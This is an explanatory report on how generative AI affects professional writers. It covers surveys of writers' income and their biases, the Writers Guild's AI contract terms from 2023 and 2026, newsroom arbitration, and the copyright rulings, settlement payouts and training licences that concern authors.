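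Writers who used AI reported being 31% more productive on average. That is well below the gain in Noy and Zhang's experiment, where a 40% cut in time meant about 67% more work per hour. The gap is plausible because a writer's week includes interviews, meetings and revisions that a chatbot does little to shorten. People may also misjudge their own productivity.

Bernoff's most advanced users, who used AI daily and for at least six kinds of task a week, had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for nonusers. This gap can't be attributed to AI alone, because advanced use also varied by occupation. About 26% of content marketers were advanced users, compared with 6% of journalists and 2% of copy editors, and writing for businesses often pays better than writing for newspapers. Income also didn't rise steadily with AI use. People who used AI for three to five kinds of task a week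 earned $100,000, slightly less than the occasional users, who earned $101,200.

Some writers seem to have gained from AI. According to ASJA, a quarter of the freelancers who were advanced AI users said it had raised their incomes, and 21% said it had raised demand for their work. But about three-quarters of this group, the freelancers best placed to benefit, reported no such rise in income.

### Who answers and who doesn't

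People who have lost work to AI have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, which makes losses look more common than they are. As an invented example, suppose 1,250 of the Society of Authors' 12,500 members, or 10%, had lost work. If 20% of them replied but only 5% of the other members did, the Society would have received about 810 replies, close to the actual number, and 31% of those would have reported lost work. A low response rate could therefore triple a result without anyone giving a false answer.

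Another bias works in the opposite direction. Writers' organisations and their sponsors mostly reach people who are still writers, so a copywriter who lost all her clients in 2023 and retrained as a nurse probably wouldn't receive the questionnaire. Beginners are also underrepresented. The writing professionals in Bernoff's survey were 51 years old on average and had a median income of $91,200, and only about 10% were under 35. If AI mainly hurts people who are trying to get their first commissions, a survey of established writers will understate the damage.

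Sponsors can influence survey results through the questions they ask and the figures they publicise. In 2026, the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators and other British groups published *Brave New World?*, a report that compiles the latest data from numerous arts organisations, according to The Stage. Publishers Weekly says it argues that creators' jobs are at serious risk unless the government regulates generative AI. The Independent reports its finding that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of AI. The groups were campaigning for protection and had little reason to highlight members whose work had grown. Their figures could still be right, and the one for illustrators isn't far above the 26% reported two years earlier.

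Academic studies partly share this problem because researchers often need unions' help to reach freelancers. Queen Mary University of London partnered with four unions, including the Society of Authors, for its study of 335 freelance creative workers.

The sponsors of Bernoff's survey had more mixed interests. Gotham Ghostwriters finds work for human writers, while Bernoff has created a chatbot that advises non-fiction authors. The report gives a lot of space to the benefits that heavy users describe, but it also reports that four in ten writers lost income.

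### How a writer learns the cause

Writers can also be wrong about why they lost work. Most of the television jobs lost in the 2023–24 season disappeared because studios made fewer series, but a writer who lost one while ChatGPT was spreading could easily have blamed AI. Conversely, clients can replace a writer with AI without admitting it.

The British monthly *Take a Break Fiction Feast*, for example, publishes short stories aimed at women, many of them by freelancers. Brooker (2026) reports that on 12 June the magazine, which is owned by Bauer Media, emailed regular contributors to say it had accepted too many stories and was pausing commissions. The email did not mention AI, so a contributor who answered a survey in mid-June would have had no reason to blame it. A second email, on 1 July, told contributors that the in-house team had begun using AI tools for its own stories.

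One of those contributors, Geoff Bagwell, had sold more than 300 stories to women's magazines over 15 years. In *AI has taken my job*, published in The Spectator in July 2026, he quotes an email that thanked him for his contributions and said that "our in-house team will be using AI tools to compile future editions".

Of the 29 stories in the July issue, 20 were credited to named authors and nine to "The Fiction Feast Team". Brooker ran several of the team's stories through the AI detector Pangram, which classified them all as entirely AI-generated. Bauer said it was running a trial in which AI wrote first drafts of some stories, while its editors supplied the ideas, edited the drafts and made all the decisions. Even by Bauer's account, the company was using AI and its existing staff to produce the kind of stories it had previously bought from freelancers.

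Bauer was also cutting costs in its British digital business, partly because fewer readers were reaching its sites from Google. The magazine might therefore have bought fewer stories even without an LLM, but it would have needed another way to fill its pages.

Two professional writers disagreed about how good the replacement was. Bagwell had asked ChatGPT for a 700-word love story a few months earlier and thought it was as good as anything he had written. Nicola Martin, another short-story author, found the team's published stories predictable and confusing, and wrote on her blog that the change would backfire. The magazine's sales over the next year will be better evidence than either writer's opinion.

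In *What AI does to a writing career*, Minihane describes losing a regular client to generative AI and later getting back some of the work. A survey in the month the client left would have recorded a larger loss than one a few months later. Minihane's editing job for another client also ended, and AI took over what remained of the work.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant asked people who had lost jobs to AI for their stories, and many copywriters responded. These accounts can show how clients replace writers but not how often, because copywriters with plenty of work had no such story to send. Some freelancers have had the opposite experience, with clients who struggle to fix an AI draft, give up, and pay them the usual rate for the whole job.

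### The adoption bind

A client can also use AI to pay a writer less without replacing her. Hasan gives the clearest account of this, based on interviews in Bangla with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Hasan found them through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. Each had completed at least three paid projects and earned more than $300, and 25 were students.

Of the 30 freelancers in the study, 21 used generative AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both. Only nine worked in marketing and writing, while 11 worked in design and media, nine in software, and one on small website and posting tasks. Of the nine in marketing and writing, six used AI, four said it was replacing work, and three reported both. The study is therefore better evidence about freelancing in general than about writers.

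Eleven of the 16 freelancers who saw AI replacing people thought it would replace somebody else. They said the threatened work was basic, was in another trade, or belonged to beginners and people who didn't update their skills. One web developer, for example, thought AI had been very bad for graphic design and content writing but that demand for web work was still high. These freelancers saw learning to use AI as a way to avoid being replaced.

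Hasan's "adoption bind" is the problem that arises when every writer uses AI to work faster and charge less. Suppose an article sells for $30 and takes three hours, so a writer earns $10 an hour. One writer starts using AI, finishes in an hour and a half, and wins more work by charging $20, which still raises her pay to about $13 an hour. Her competitors then adopt AI, and bidding pushes the price down to $15. Everyone is back to $10 an hour but has to sell twice as many articles to earn the same income. A writer can't escape by giving up AI at that point, because she would earn only $5 an hour.

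Clients can push prices down just by saying they could use AI. Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, told Hasan that clients sometimes offer less than she asks. When she asks why, they say, "I can do this with AI, too." She can't tell whether a client could or would do so. Suppose she has asked for $100, the client offers $75, and she has no other work that week. Refusing would earn her more on average only if she is more than 75% sure that the client will give in. With many freelancers bidding for the same job, she would seldom be that confident, so the claim can lower her pay even if AI would have done the job badly.

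Other freelancers gave different reasons for lower prices. Sajjad Hossain, who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, recalled an unwritten rule in his community that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. People now charge $1 to $3. He mainly blamed underbidding by inexperienced freelancers, and to a lesser extent design templates and AI. His move also shows how losses can spread between fields, because a designer who switches to writing competes with writers for work.

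Only three of the 30 people Hasan interviewed described pressure on prices directly, two of them in marketing and writing. Nobody said that their own use of AI had lowered what they could charge. Hasan interviewed no clients, and an LLM first classified the answers, which only Hasan then checked. The adoption bind is therefore a plausible explanation that still needs testing. Hasan suggests tracking what clients offer for the same kind of task over time, and what share of jobs goes to new accounts, which would show whether beginners can still find work.

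### Comparing the answers with the records

The surveys of freelancers are broadly compatible with the platform studies, in which writers lost an average of roughly 8% to 14% of their jobs in ChatGPT's first year. If 40% of freelancers lost income and the rest saw no change, an average loss of that size would mean that the affected writers lost 20% to 35% on average. This comparison is rough because the platform figures count jobs, not income, and end in 2023, and because most of the freelancers on those platforms live in poorer countries than Bernoff's respondents probably do.

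Salaried writers' answers also fit the employment records. Only one in ten of those working for corporations and agencies had seen colleagues laid off because of AI. Even this probably overstates job losses, because if a company dismisses one of its 20 writers, the other 19 can report it. But employees are less likely to notice a vacancy that the company never advertises, and payroll data suggest that AI may have reduced hiring of young workers more than it has caused layoffs.

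Novelists who lose copywriting or translation work may finish just as many novels, at least until they need another job to pay the bills. The 39% in the Cambridge survey is therefore compatible with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that established authors' output has not fallen.

New earnings surveys could test this by asking for actual amounts from each kind of work before asking anything about AI. There is little recent data to compare with. The University of Cambridge's results, published in November 2025, still cited the £7,000 median from the 2022 survey of British authors. Gotham Ghostwriters (2026) is repeating its survey with Bernoff and plans to publish in early 2027. If the same people answer again, the organisers could see whose income has changed, instead of comparing one group of volunteers with another.

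## Union contracts and arbitration over AI

Freelancers who lose work to AI can usually do little except look for other clients. American screenwriters can strike for better terms. They did so in 2023, partly over AI, although it had replaced few if any of them by then. Their contract now sets minimum pay for a writer who starts from machine-written text, but it doesn't require studios to make the films and series that employ writers.

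### The 2023 strike

When talks broke down at the start of May 2023, the guild wanted the studios to agree that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text could not count as the source of a script, and that nobody could train AI on scripts written under the contract. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings about new technology, according to the WGA's comparison of the two sides' positions, published after the strike (WGA, 2023).

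*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers mainly feared being hired only to revise AI drafts at a lower fee. Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place* and sat on the Writers Guild's bargaining committee, thought the companies might not need writers at all by 2026. He was guessing about software that didn't exist yet, but the guild normally negotiates every three years, so if it had waited for proof, its next chance to bargain over AI would have been in 2026.

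AI was only one issue in the strike. The guild also wanted higher minimum pay, a minimum number of writers on each series and residuals that rose with a show's audience. It valued its demands at $429 million a year, the studios' offer at $86 million and the final deal at $233 million. The strike lasted 148 days, but there is no way to tell how long writers would have stayed out over AI alone.

They got most of what they wanted on the first two AI demands, though in different words. They did not get the ban on training.

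### The AI clauses

The AI terms are in Article 72 of the Minimum Basic Agreement, and the WGA (2023) published them in full in its memorandum of agreement. They cover generative AI, such as ChatGPT. They exclude older visual effects software and programs that perform "operational and analytical functions", so a studio can still use conventional software to analyse a script.

**What counts as writing.** Under Article 72, neither kind of AI is a person, so neither can be a "writer", and nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts, stories and treatments it covers. In its own summary, reproduced in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), the guild goes further and tells members that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". The article excludes AI output from the definition but does not ban studios from using it.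 If a studio filmed an AI screenplay word for word, without giving a writer anything to work on, the rules on pay and credit would not obviously apply.

The guild could argue that such a studio had broken the companies' promise not to "publish or exploit" AI text to evade those rules. Copyright law may be a stronger deterrent, because the studio might be unable to stop others from copying a machine-written script.

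**Pay and credit.** A company that gives a writer unpublished AI text as the basis for a script has to treat the writer as if the text didn't exist. The text doesn't count as "assigned material", which would lower the writer's fee, or as "source material", like a novel that a writer adapts, which would affect the credit. The writer also can't lose "separated rights" because of the text. The author of an original script keeps these rights, which include payments for sequels.

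These protections apply only to text that nobody has published or used before. The promise about evasion is meant to stop a studio from putting an AI-written story on sale for a day, calling it a book and hiring someone to adapt it at a lower fee. But a studio could apparently still buy the film rights to an AI-written novel that a stranger published on Amazon, since the stranger wasn't trying to evade anything. For a high-budget film, the minimum fee for adapting existing material is $23,077 lower than for an original screenplay.

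The company has to tell writers if it gives them AI-generated text. The WGA's guide for members says this includes AI-generated notes on a script. Writers can't easily check, because an executive may paste a chatbot's comments into an email without mentioning it, and AI detectors are unreliable on a few lines of text. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* also tells writers to refuse AI transcription of their pitches, because a transcript gives the studio a written version of an idea it hasn't paid for.

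A company can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though it can require one that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent and has to follow its policies. If the company agrees, the script counts as the writer's own work, and the writer gets the usual fee and credit.

*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from the labour-relations consultancy LRI Online, argues that Article 72 protects studios as much as writers and isn't necessarily a union victory. The first claim is fair, because the consent rule lets studios refuse any use of AI that might weaken their copyright. But before the strike the studios had offered nothing on AI except meetings, and the rule on pay costs them money whenever they start from an AI draft.

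The guild and the studios did not settle whether studios or AI companies may train models on scripts. The guild, and writers who have kept certain rights in their work, reserved the right to argue that the law or the contract forbids it. As before the strike, they have a legal claim that they would still have to win.

Each company must meet the guild at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss its current and planned uses of AI in development and production. The meetings can be confidential, so the guild may know much more than it can publish about whether studios are using AI to generate scripts.

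### What a writer earns for rewriting an AI draft

Suppose a studio has an LLM write a screenplay for a film with a budget of $5 million or more. It gives the draft to a writer, Anna, with no other material, and asks her to rewrite it. Anna counts as the first writer, so under the rates in force until May 2027, the studio owes her at least $126,899, which is $103,822 for a screenplay plus $23,077 because it has assigned her no material. The minimum for rewriting a screenplay is $46,152.

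The studio then hires Ben to rewrite Anna's version. Ben gets the ordinary rewrite minimum of $46,152, because Anna's script is literary material. The arbitrators who decide the film's credits have to consider her script, but they can't treat the LLM as an earlier writer.

The table applies the same rule to two other jobs, using figures from the WGA and from AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026).

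| What the studio provides | Minimum if AI text counted as a person's work | Minimum under Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI screenplay, film costing $5 million or more | $46,152 | $126,899 |
| AI screenplay, cheaper film | $30,273 | $61,990 |
| AI story for a one-hour network drama | $31,225 | $47,460 |

At these rates, a studio saves nothing on Anna's fee by generating the draft first. It could still save time or cheaply test whether an idea is worth developing. It might also skip the treatment, which would have added $46,316 to the minimum. But studios could already commission a script without a treatment, so writers were no worse off in that respect under Article 72.

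The fee can also determine whether a writer has health insurance. From July 2027, a writer will have to earn $53,773 in a year to qualify for the guild's plan. The minimum fee for a rewrite will then be $47,537, which is not enough on its own. Anna's job would pay $130,706, which is above the threshold.

Credit affects residuals too. Until 2026, a writer who adapted source material received about two-thirds of the fixed residual for a television episode. For a one-hour episode on one of the largest streaming services, that would be $23,216 in the first year instead of $33,514, according to the WGA. If an AI-written story had counted as source material, the writer would have lost the difference. The 2026 contract pays the full residual for adaptations, provided nobody else has a story credit.

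These figures are minimums. A screenwriter who normally earns $600,000 for a first draft could be offered $300,000 to rework an AI version without the studio breaking the contract. The protection is strongest for people paid at or near the minimum, a group that included about half of television writers before the strike.

### The 2026 contract

The guild's negotiators went into the 2026 talks fairly satisfied with Article 72. One of them, the screenwriter John August, said its protections had "held up" and that studios weren't trying to replace writers with AI, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. Employment records partly support this, since screenwriters' average earnings did not fall between 2022 and 2024, but negotiators also have reason to praise a deal they helped win.

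The guild now asked for payment both for training and for what the trained systems produce. August accepted that the studios own the copyright in the scripts, but he argued that writers receive residuals when a studio sells their work again, and that licensing it to an AI company is another such sale.

Suppose a studio licenses 1,000 film scripts to an AI company for $10 million. If writers received 1.2%, the share they get when a studio licenses a film to a streaming service, they would earn a total of $120,000, or $120 a script. Though modest, that formula would have established that writers were owed payment for such licenses.

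They didn't get it. The studios refused to set any payment because none of them was about to make such a deal, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. The studios pointed to Disney's $1 billion partnership with OpenAI, which had recently collapsed when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* adds that the issue stalled fairly quickly.

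This was a reasonable argument for not spending long on the subject, but a weak one for leaving the price open for four years. A percentage is easier to agree on before anyone knows how much money is involved. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel told TheWrap that studios would probably hold off on big licences until the courts had settled whether AI companies need permission to train on creative work. The courts could easily settle that before the contract expires.

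### Notice, but no ban

The new clause requires a company to notify the guild in writing when it licenses scripts for AI training. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The memorandum published by the WGA (2026) does not ban training or require writers' consent, contrary to reports on some automated news sites.

The duty to give notice is also narrow. It applies only if the company licenses the material to an outside business, receives compensation, and knows that the material will train a commercial, publicly available system that creates new outputs. A studio doesn't have to tell the guild under this clause if it trains its own private model on its own scripts or licenses them to an AI company with the same owner. If a studio accepted free software instead of cash, the two sides might dispute whether that was compensation.

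The clause sets no deadline for the notice, so the studio can sign before giving it. By the time the guild asks for a meeting, the AI company may already have the scripts. The studio must attend and discuss the licence, but it can decline to pay.

In its summary, the WGA says the clause covers licences for scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the memorandum refers only to literary material. The difference could matter if a studio licensed finished films, rather than screenplays, to train a video generator. The WGA warns in the summary that the memorandum takes precedence.

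The older terms still require studios to discuss their own use of AI with the guild at the twice-yearly meetings. The new clause also preserves the guild's right under federal labour law to request information it needs to enforce the contract. A studio may not have to announce that it is training a private model, but it could have trouble hiding the training if the guild asks.

### Why the guild settled

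The guild's health plan lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024. Studios pay into it in proportion to what writers earn, so the shortage of work reduced the plan's income while medical costs rose. In the new contract, the studios agreed to raise their contribution from 13% of covered earnings to 16.25%, and then to 16.75%. The guild expects the changes to bring in at least $321 million, including $280 million in new money from the studios.

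In return, the studios got a four-year contract instead of a three-year one, running from May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The guild told members it had accepted the extra year to get the health money. So the fall in employment, which had little to do with AI, probably weakened the guild's position on AI. A union whose members had plenty of work could have used more of its bargaining power on licensing.

WGA members approved the new studio deal with 90.4% of 4,738 votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). Most of the opposition was about health insurance, which will cost writers more and be harder to qualify for. Before the vote, several members told The Ankler they were seriously considering voting no.

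The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the AI terms fairly light and said they would make licensing only slightly more difficult. The length of the contract makes this criticism more serious, because writers have agreed to terms that will last until 2030 without knowing what AI will be able to do by then. Three and a half years before the 2026 deal, ChatGPT hadn't been released. August pointed out that the guild had signed four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later gone back to three, but going back to shorter contracts later wouldn't help writers if a studio sells its scripts in 2027.

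The counterargument is that Article 72 applies however good the models are. Even an AI draft that every executive likes isn't literary material, and the first person to rewrite it still gets a first writer's pay. The pay rules could become more valuable as AI drafts improve, because without the rules studios would have more reason to use those drafts.

### Newsrooms

Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the screenwriters' deal would be a model for other creative industries. Journalists can't copy much of it directly. Staff reporters earn salaries, so they have no first-draft fee to protect, and few receive anything like residuals. Their unions have concentrated on notice, editorial standards and layoffs.

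The best-known test of such a clause took place at Politico, the American political news company. Its contract with the PEN Guild, the journalists' union, required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing technology that would significantly affect their jobs, so that the two sides could bargain over it. When the company used AI for newsgathering, the contract also required human oversight and compliance with the newsroom's ethical standards.

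The union objected to two products. One published live AI summaries of events during the 2024 campaign, including the Democratic convention. The other, built with the company Capitol AI, let paying subscribers generate policy reports from Politico's journalism. Politico argued that the second tool was outside the newsroom, so editorial rules did not apply to it.

In late 2025, the arbitrator ruled that both products violated Politico's union contract. The company had not given the union the required notice or a chance to bargain, and the tools lacked proper human oversight. The finding about the subscribers' tool matters more for other newsrooms, because AI rules would protect little if a publisher could avoid them by having its product department build the software.

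The case also shows how slowly this kind of protection works. The ruling came more than a year after the August 2024 convention, by which time the summaries had long since served their purpose. The clause gives journalists time to object and a say in how the company uses the software, but it does not let the union veto a product. If Politico had given the union 60 days' notice and bargained in good faith, it might have been able to launch both tools anyway, with better checking.

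Other newsrooms have also negotiated AI terms. WGA East, which represents many digital journalists, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has won strong protections in several online media contracts. The value of such terms depends on their wording. A rule that an editor must check AI articles protects readers and perhaps the editor's job, but a publisher can follow it and still employ fewer reporters. A ban on AI-related layoffs goes further, though a publisher that has lost 40% of its search traffic can truthfully give another reason for cutting staff. McClatchy attributed its 2026 layoffs to business performance, and a union would have found it hard to prove otherwise.

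Staff at WGA West, the writers' guild, went on strike against the guild in February 2026, seeking AI protections, a pay scale and a promotion system. They were still on strike when screenwriters approved their own contract in April.

### Canada

Canadian screenwriters have also bargained over AI. In 2024, members of the Writers Guild of Canada voted to authorise a strike, then reached an agreement with producers that included protections against AI, without having to strike. The long American strike had presumably made the threat more believable. It had also given producers in both countries terms that the largest studios could accept.

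A national agreement can protect writers only on the productions it covers. British screenwriters already accept buy-outs from streaming services that would owe them residuals under an American contract. If AI terms differ as much as residuals do, an international company could develop AI-assisted scripts wherever the rules are weakest.

### What bargaining can't reach

All these agreements regulate how companies treat the writers they employ. The law firm Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* similarly describes the 2026 writers', actors' and directors' deals as governing AI use. The agreements don't guarantee a number of jobs, so American studios didn't break the guild's contract when they made over a third fewer series in 2023–24.

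The guild's one rule on the number of writers, in effect since the strike, requires at least five on a series with seven to twelve episodes and at least six on a series with thirteen or more. The guild had asked for eight writers on a ten-episode season. In 2023–24, the average series had eight writing jobs, so a typical series could cut two or three of them and still satisfy the rule. A series is exempt if one person writes every episode, and AI might make that more practical.

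The contract doesn't guarantee how long a writers' room stays open, either. Once a studio has ordered a series, it has to employ the minimum staff for 20 weeks or until the room closes, whichever is shorter. A staff writer on minimum pay earns $103,280 for 20 weeks. If AI helped the room finish in 14 weeks, she would earn $78,358, even with the higher weekly rate for the shorter job, and the studio would still have complied with Article 72.

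Most writers have no such contract. American labour law gives employees the right to bargain collectively, but competition law generally treats independent contractors who agree on prices as a cartel. If 500 freelance copywriters jointly refused to edit AI drafts for less than $60 an hour, their clients could take them to court. The Authors Guild can lobby, sue and advise novelists on their contracts, but it can't negotiate minimum advances with publishers or call a strike.

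In exchange for this right, screenwriters generally work as employees and the studios own the copyright in what they write, as August acknowledged. The guild has therefore had to ask the studios to defend scripts against AI companies. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven studios, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work. Novelists usually keep their copyright, so they can sue an AI company or sell it a licence themselves. Freelancers who sell all their rights for a flat fee often have neither union protection nor copyright.

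## Copyright payments, disclosure laws and public support for writers

Copyright settlements and licences mostly pay writers for existing work, without giving anyone a reason to buy their next book. Disclosure laws, human-authorship labels and hiring subsidies are meant to keep people paying for human writing, while a basic income supports writers whether or not their work sells. The largest payment so far came from a copyright suit, but it was for downloading pirated books, not for training AI on them.

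### Two rulings on training

American copyright law allows copying without permission if it is "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for it. A use with a new purpose is "transformative", which helps the defendant. AI companies argue that training is transformative because it uses books to teach a model to write other things. Authors reply that what the model writes competes with their books.

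Two judges in the same federal court in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI on books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors, Judge William Alsup decided that training on legally acquired books was fair use but that Anthropic's piracy was not. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that he allowed a class action only over the piracy, so his ruling on training applies only to the three named authors.

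In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but on narrower grounds. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use of 13 authors' books to train its Llama model highly transformative. The authors therefore needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. Authors with better evidence could still win before the same judge.

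If other courts follow Alsup's ruling, authors will get very little. When a company buys a new $30 hardback, scans it and trains on it, the author gets only the ordinary royalty, which is at most $3.30 at a rate of 11%. The author gets nothing if the company buys a second-hand copy.

### Market dilution

Chhabria also thought AI companies could often be defeated by the market dilution theory, which holds that large numbers of machine-written works harm authors' sales even if no single work copies theirs. He thought the theory would apply better to typical romance and spy novels than to the work of famous authors. Alsup rejected it, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

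Authors now have some of the evidence that was missing in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate, using a model, that human-written e-books released in 2025 lost about 5% of their readers to AI books (range roughly 3% to 9%). Chakrabarty and colleagues found lower early revenue per human-written novel in seven of eight genres.

Those losses are harder to connect to the copying of a particular book. If Meta had left one romance author's novels out of its training data, Llama would have written almost the same romances, and she would have faced the same competition. Her lawyers could answer that courts also consider what would happen if everyone copied this way. A model trained without any copyrighted novels might write much worse romances. But nobody has shown how much worse, and a company could train on novels whose copyright has expired.

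Chakrabarty and colleagues' style experiment provides more direct evidence, because expert judges preferred the AI's excerpts only after the researchers trained it on an author's complete works. This evidence helps an author when someone has trained an AI on her books to imitate her, but it is less useful against a general chatbot, because her books were a tiny part of its training data.

A more basic objection to the dilution theory is that copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. A human novelist who learns from reading thrillers can take readers from the people who wrote them without owing them anything. Supporters of the theory reply that no human reader could learn from millions of books and then help thousands of customers write new ones. Judges have to decide whether this difference matters under a law that Congress wrote long before LLMs existed.

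### The cases still in progress

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training. It upheld a victory for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, over Ross Intelligence, a defunct AI start-up. Ross had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points in a court decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes the opposite view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

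Novelists can't rely too heavily on the Third Circuit's ruling in the dispute between Westlaw and Ross. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists other differences: headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with Westlaw. The first difference favours novelists, since copyright protects creative work more strongly than factual summaries. The second favours AI companies, because a chatbot has many uses besides writing novels. The ruling also binds only courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, which the Third Circuit covers, whereas the main authors' cases are in New York and California.

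In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is considering motions on whether OpenAI's training was fair use. In a brief supporting the authors and publishers, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that unlicensed training harms an existing market for training licences. Both California judges had rejected this kind of argument as circular. An author can lose a licence fee only if the company needed her permission, so the lost fee can't be the reason permission was necessary. The Alliance's argument becomes somewhat stronger as more AI companies choose to pay for licences, though some may be paying mainly to avoid lawsuits.

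In June 2026, the 13 authors in the Meta case, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, asked Chhabria for permission to appeal (MediaPost, *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training*, 2026). Chhabria has set the first trial over Meta's alleged book piracy, in a suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, for 3 May 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3*, 2026).

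### What the Anthropic settlement pays

Anthropic had won the part of the case about training but still faced a trial over piracy. American law sets damages for each infringed work, usually between $750 and $150,000. For the 482,460 books on the final list, that would be between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the class action settlement final approval in July 2026. The amounts in the table come from the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

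| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per book, for 440,490 claimed books | $3,127 |
| Author's share, if the publisher takes half | $1,564 |

The lawyers had originally asked for $300 million. If the judge had agreed, each book would have received about $450 less.

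For trade and university press books, the default is an even split of the $3,127 payment between author and publisher, which gives a sole author $1,564 before tax. The median full-time American author earned $10,000 from books in 2022 and $20,000 from all writing-related work, so $1,564 equals about eight weeks of book income, or about 8% of the year's writing-related income. Two co-authors would get $782 each. An author who self-published the book, or who has regained the rights from her publisher, receives the full $3,127.

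Every eligible book in the Anthropic settlement earns the same amount, whether it is a bestseller or out of print, which favours people who have written many books. A romance novelist with 20 eligible titles and a publisher for each would get about $31,000, roughly a year's book income for a full-time romance writer. Publishers receive even more because they have a share in so many titles. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts Bloomsbury's share at about $21 million for 14,087 titles.

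Some publishers initially claimed the whole payment for a book. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that several told the settlement administrator this was a mistake, and that the administrator was correcting the claims. An author who disagrees with her publisher about the split can take the dispute to a court-appointed special master, whose decision is final.

Authors started receiving payments in late November 2026. The first instalment, roughly 70% of the total, is $2,203.56 per book, or about $1,102 for an author who receives half. The rest should follow once Anthropic makes its final deposit, which it owes within 30 days of its November stock market flotation.

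The settlement covers only books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries. Each book also needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to be made before the download or within three months of publication. Many self-publishers and foreign authors never register, and some publishers failed to register books they should have. The Authors Guild reports that Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost through such failures. Journalists and copywriters get nothing for their articles and product pages, although AI companies have trained on a lot of such text.

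Some authors objected that $3,000 a book was far too little when the law allows up to $150,000. Martínez-Olguín replied that they could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that even a victory could have led to years of appeals. This is a convincing reason to settle, and most rights holders seem to have agreed. Claims covered 91.3% of the books, and only 350 people or companies validly opted out by the deadline, covering 1,802 books.

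Others wanted Anthropic to license books in future, credit its sources or delete its models, but the judge decided that these requests went beyond the case. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but can keep its models. It told the court that it had not used the pirated collections to train any commercially released model. Authors can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. The settlement compensates them for past piracy but does not require Anthropic to pay for legally acquired books or limit how many novels people write with Claude.

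### Training licences

Licences pay writers for the use of their work in AI training. In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins asked some non-fiction authors to let an AI company train on their books for three years. It offered each author $2,500 per title and would keep the same amount. The Authors Guild welcomed the fact that authors could refuse, but argued that half was too much for the publisher, which has little to do once the author has agreed.

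The author's share comes to $833 a year per book, about 8% of the median full-time author's book income. If AI books take 5% of her sales, she loses $500 a year and comes out ahead, but at 9% she loses $900, more than the licence pays. Most authors would be better off accepting the licence in either case, because one author's refusal hardly affects the competition she faces. If all authors refused together, they might get a higher price or make the models worse, but they can't easily organise this without a union.

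News publishers have signed much bigger deals. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's software. It also reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. News Corp's $50 million a year would pay about 800 American reporters at the median salary, but publishers don't have to spend licence money on reporters. France's Le Monde has agreed to share a quarter of such revenue with its journalists. Freelancers who sold their copyright usually get no share of licence money.

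Writers with too little bargaining power to negotiate their own licences could use a collecting society, which sells one licence for many writers' work and divides the proceeds. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency announced in 2025 that it was developing a collective licence for AI training with the societies that represent authors and publishers. The payments would probably be small. If the licence raised £20 million a year, and half went to publishers and the rest to 100,000 writers, the average writer would receive £100 a year.

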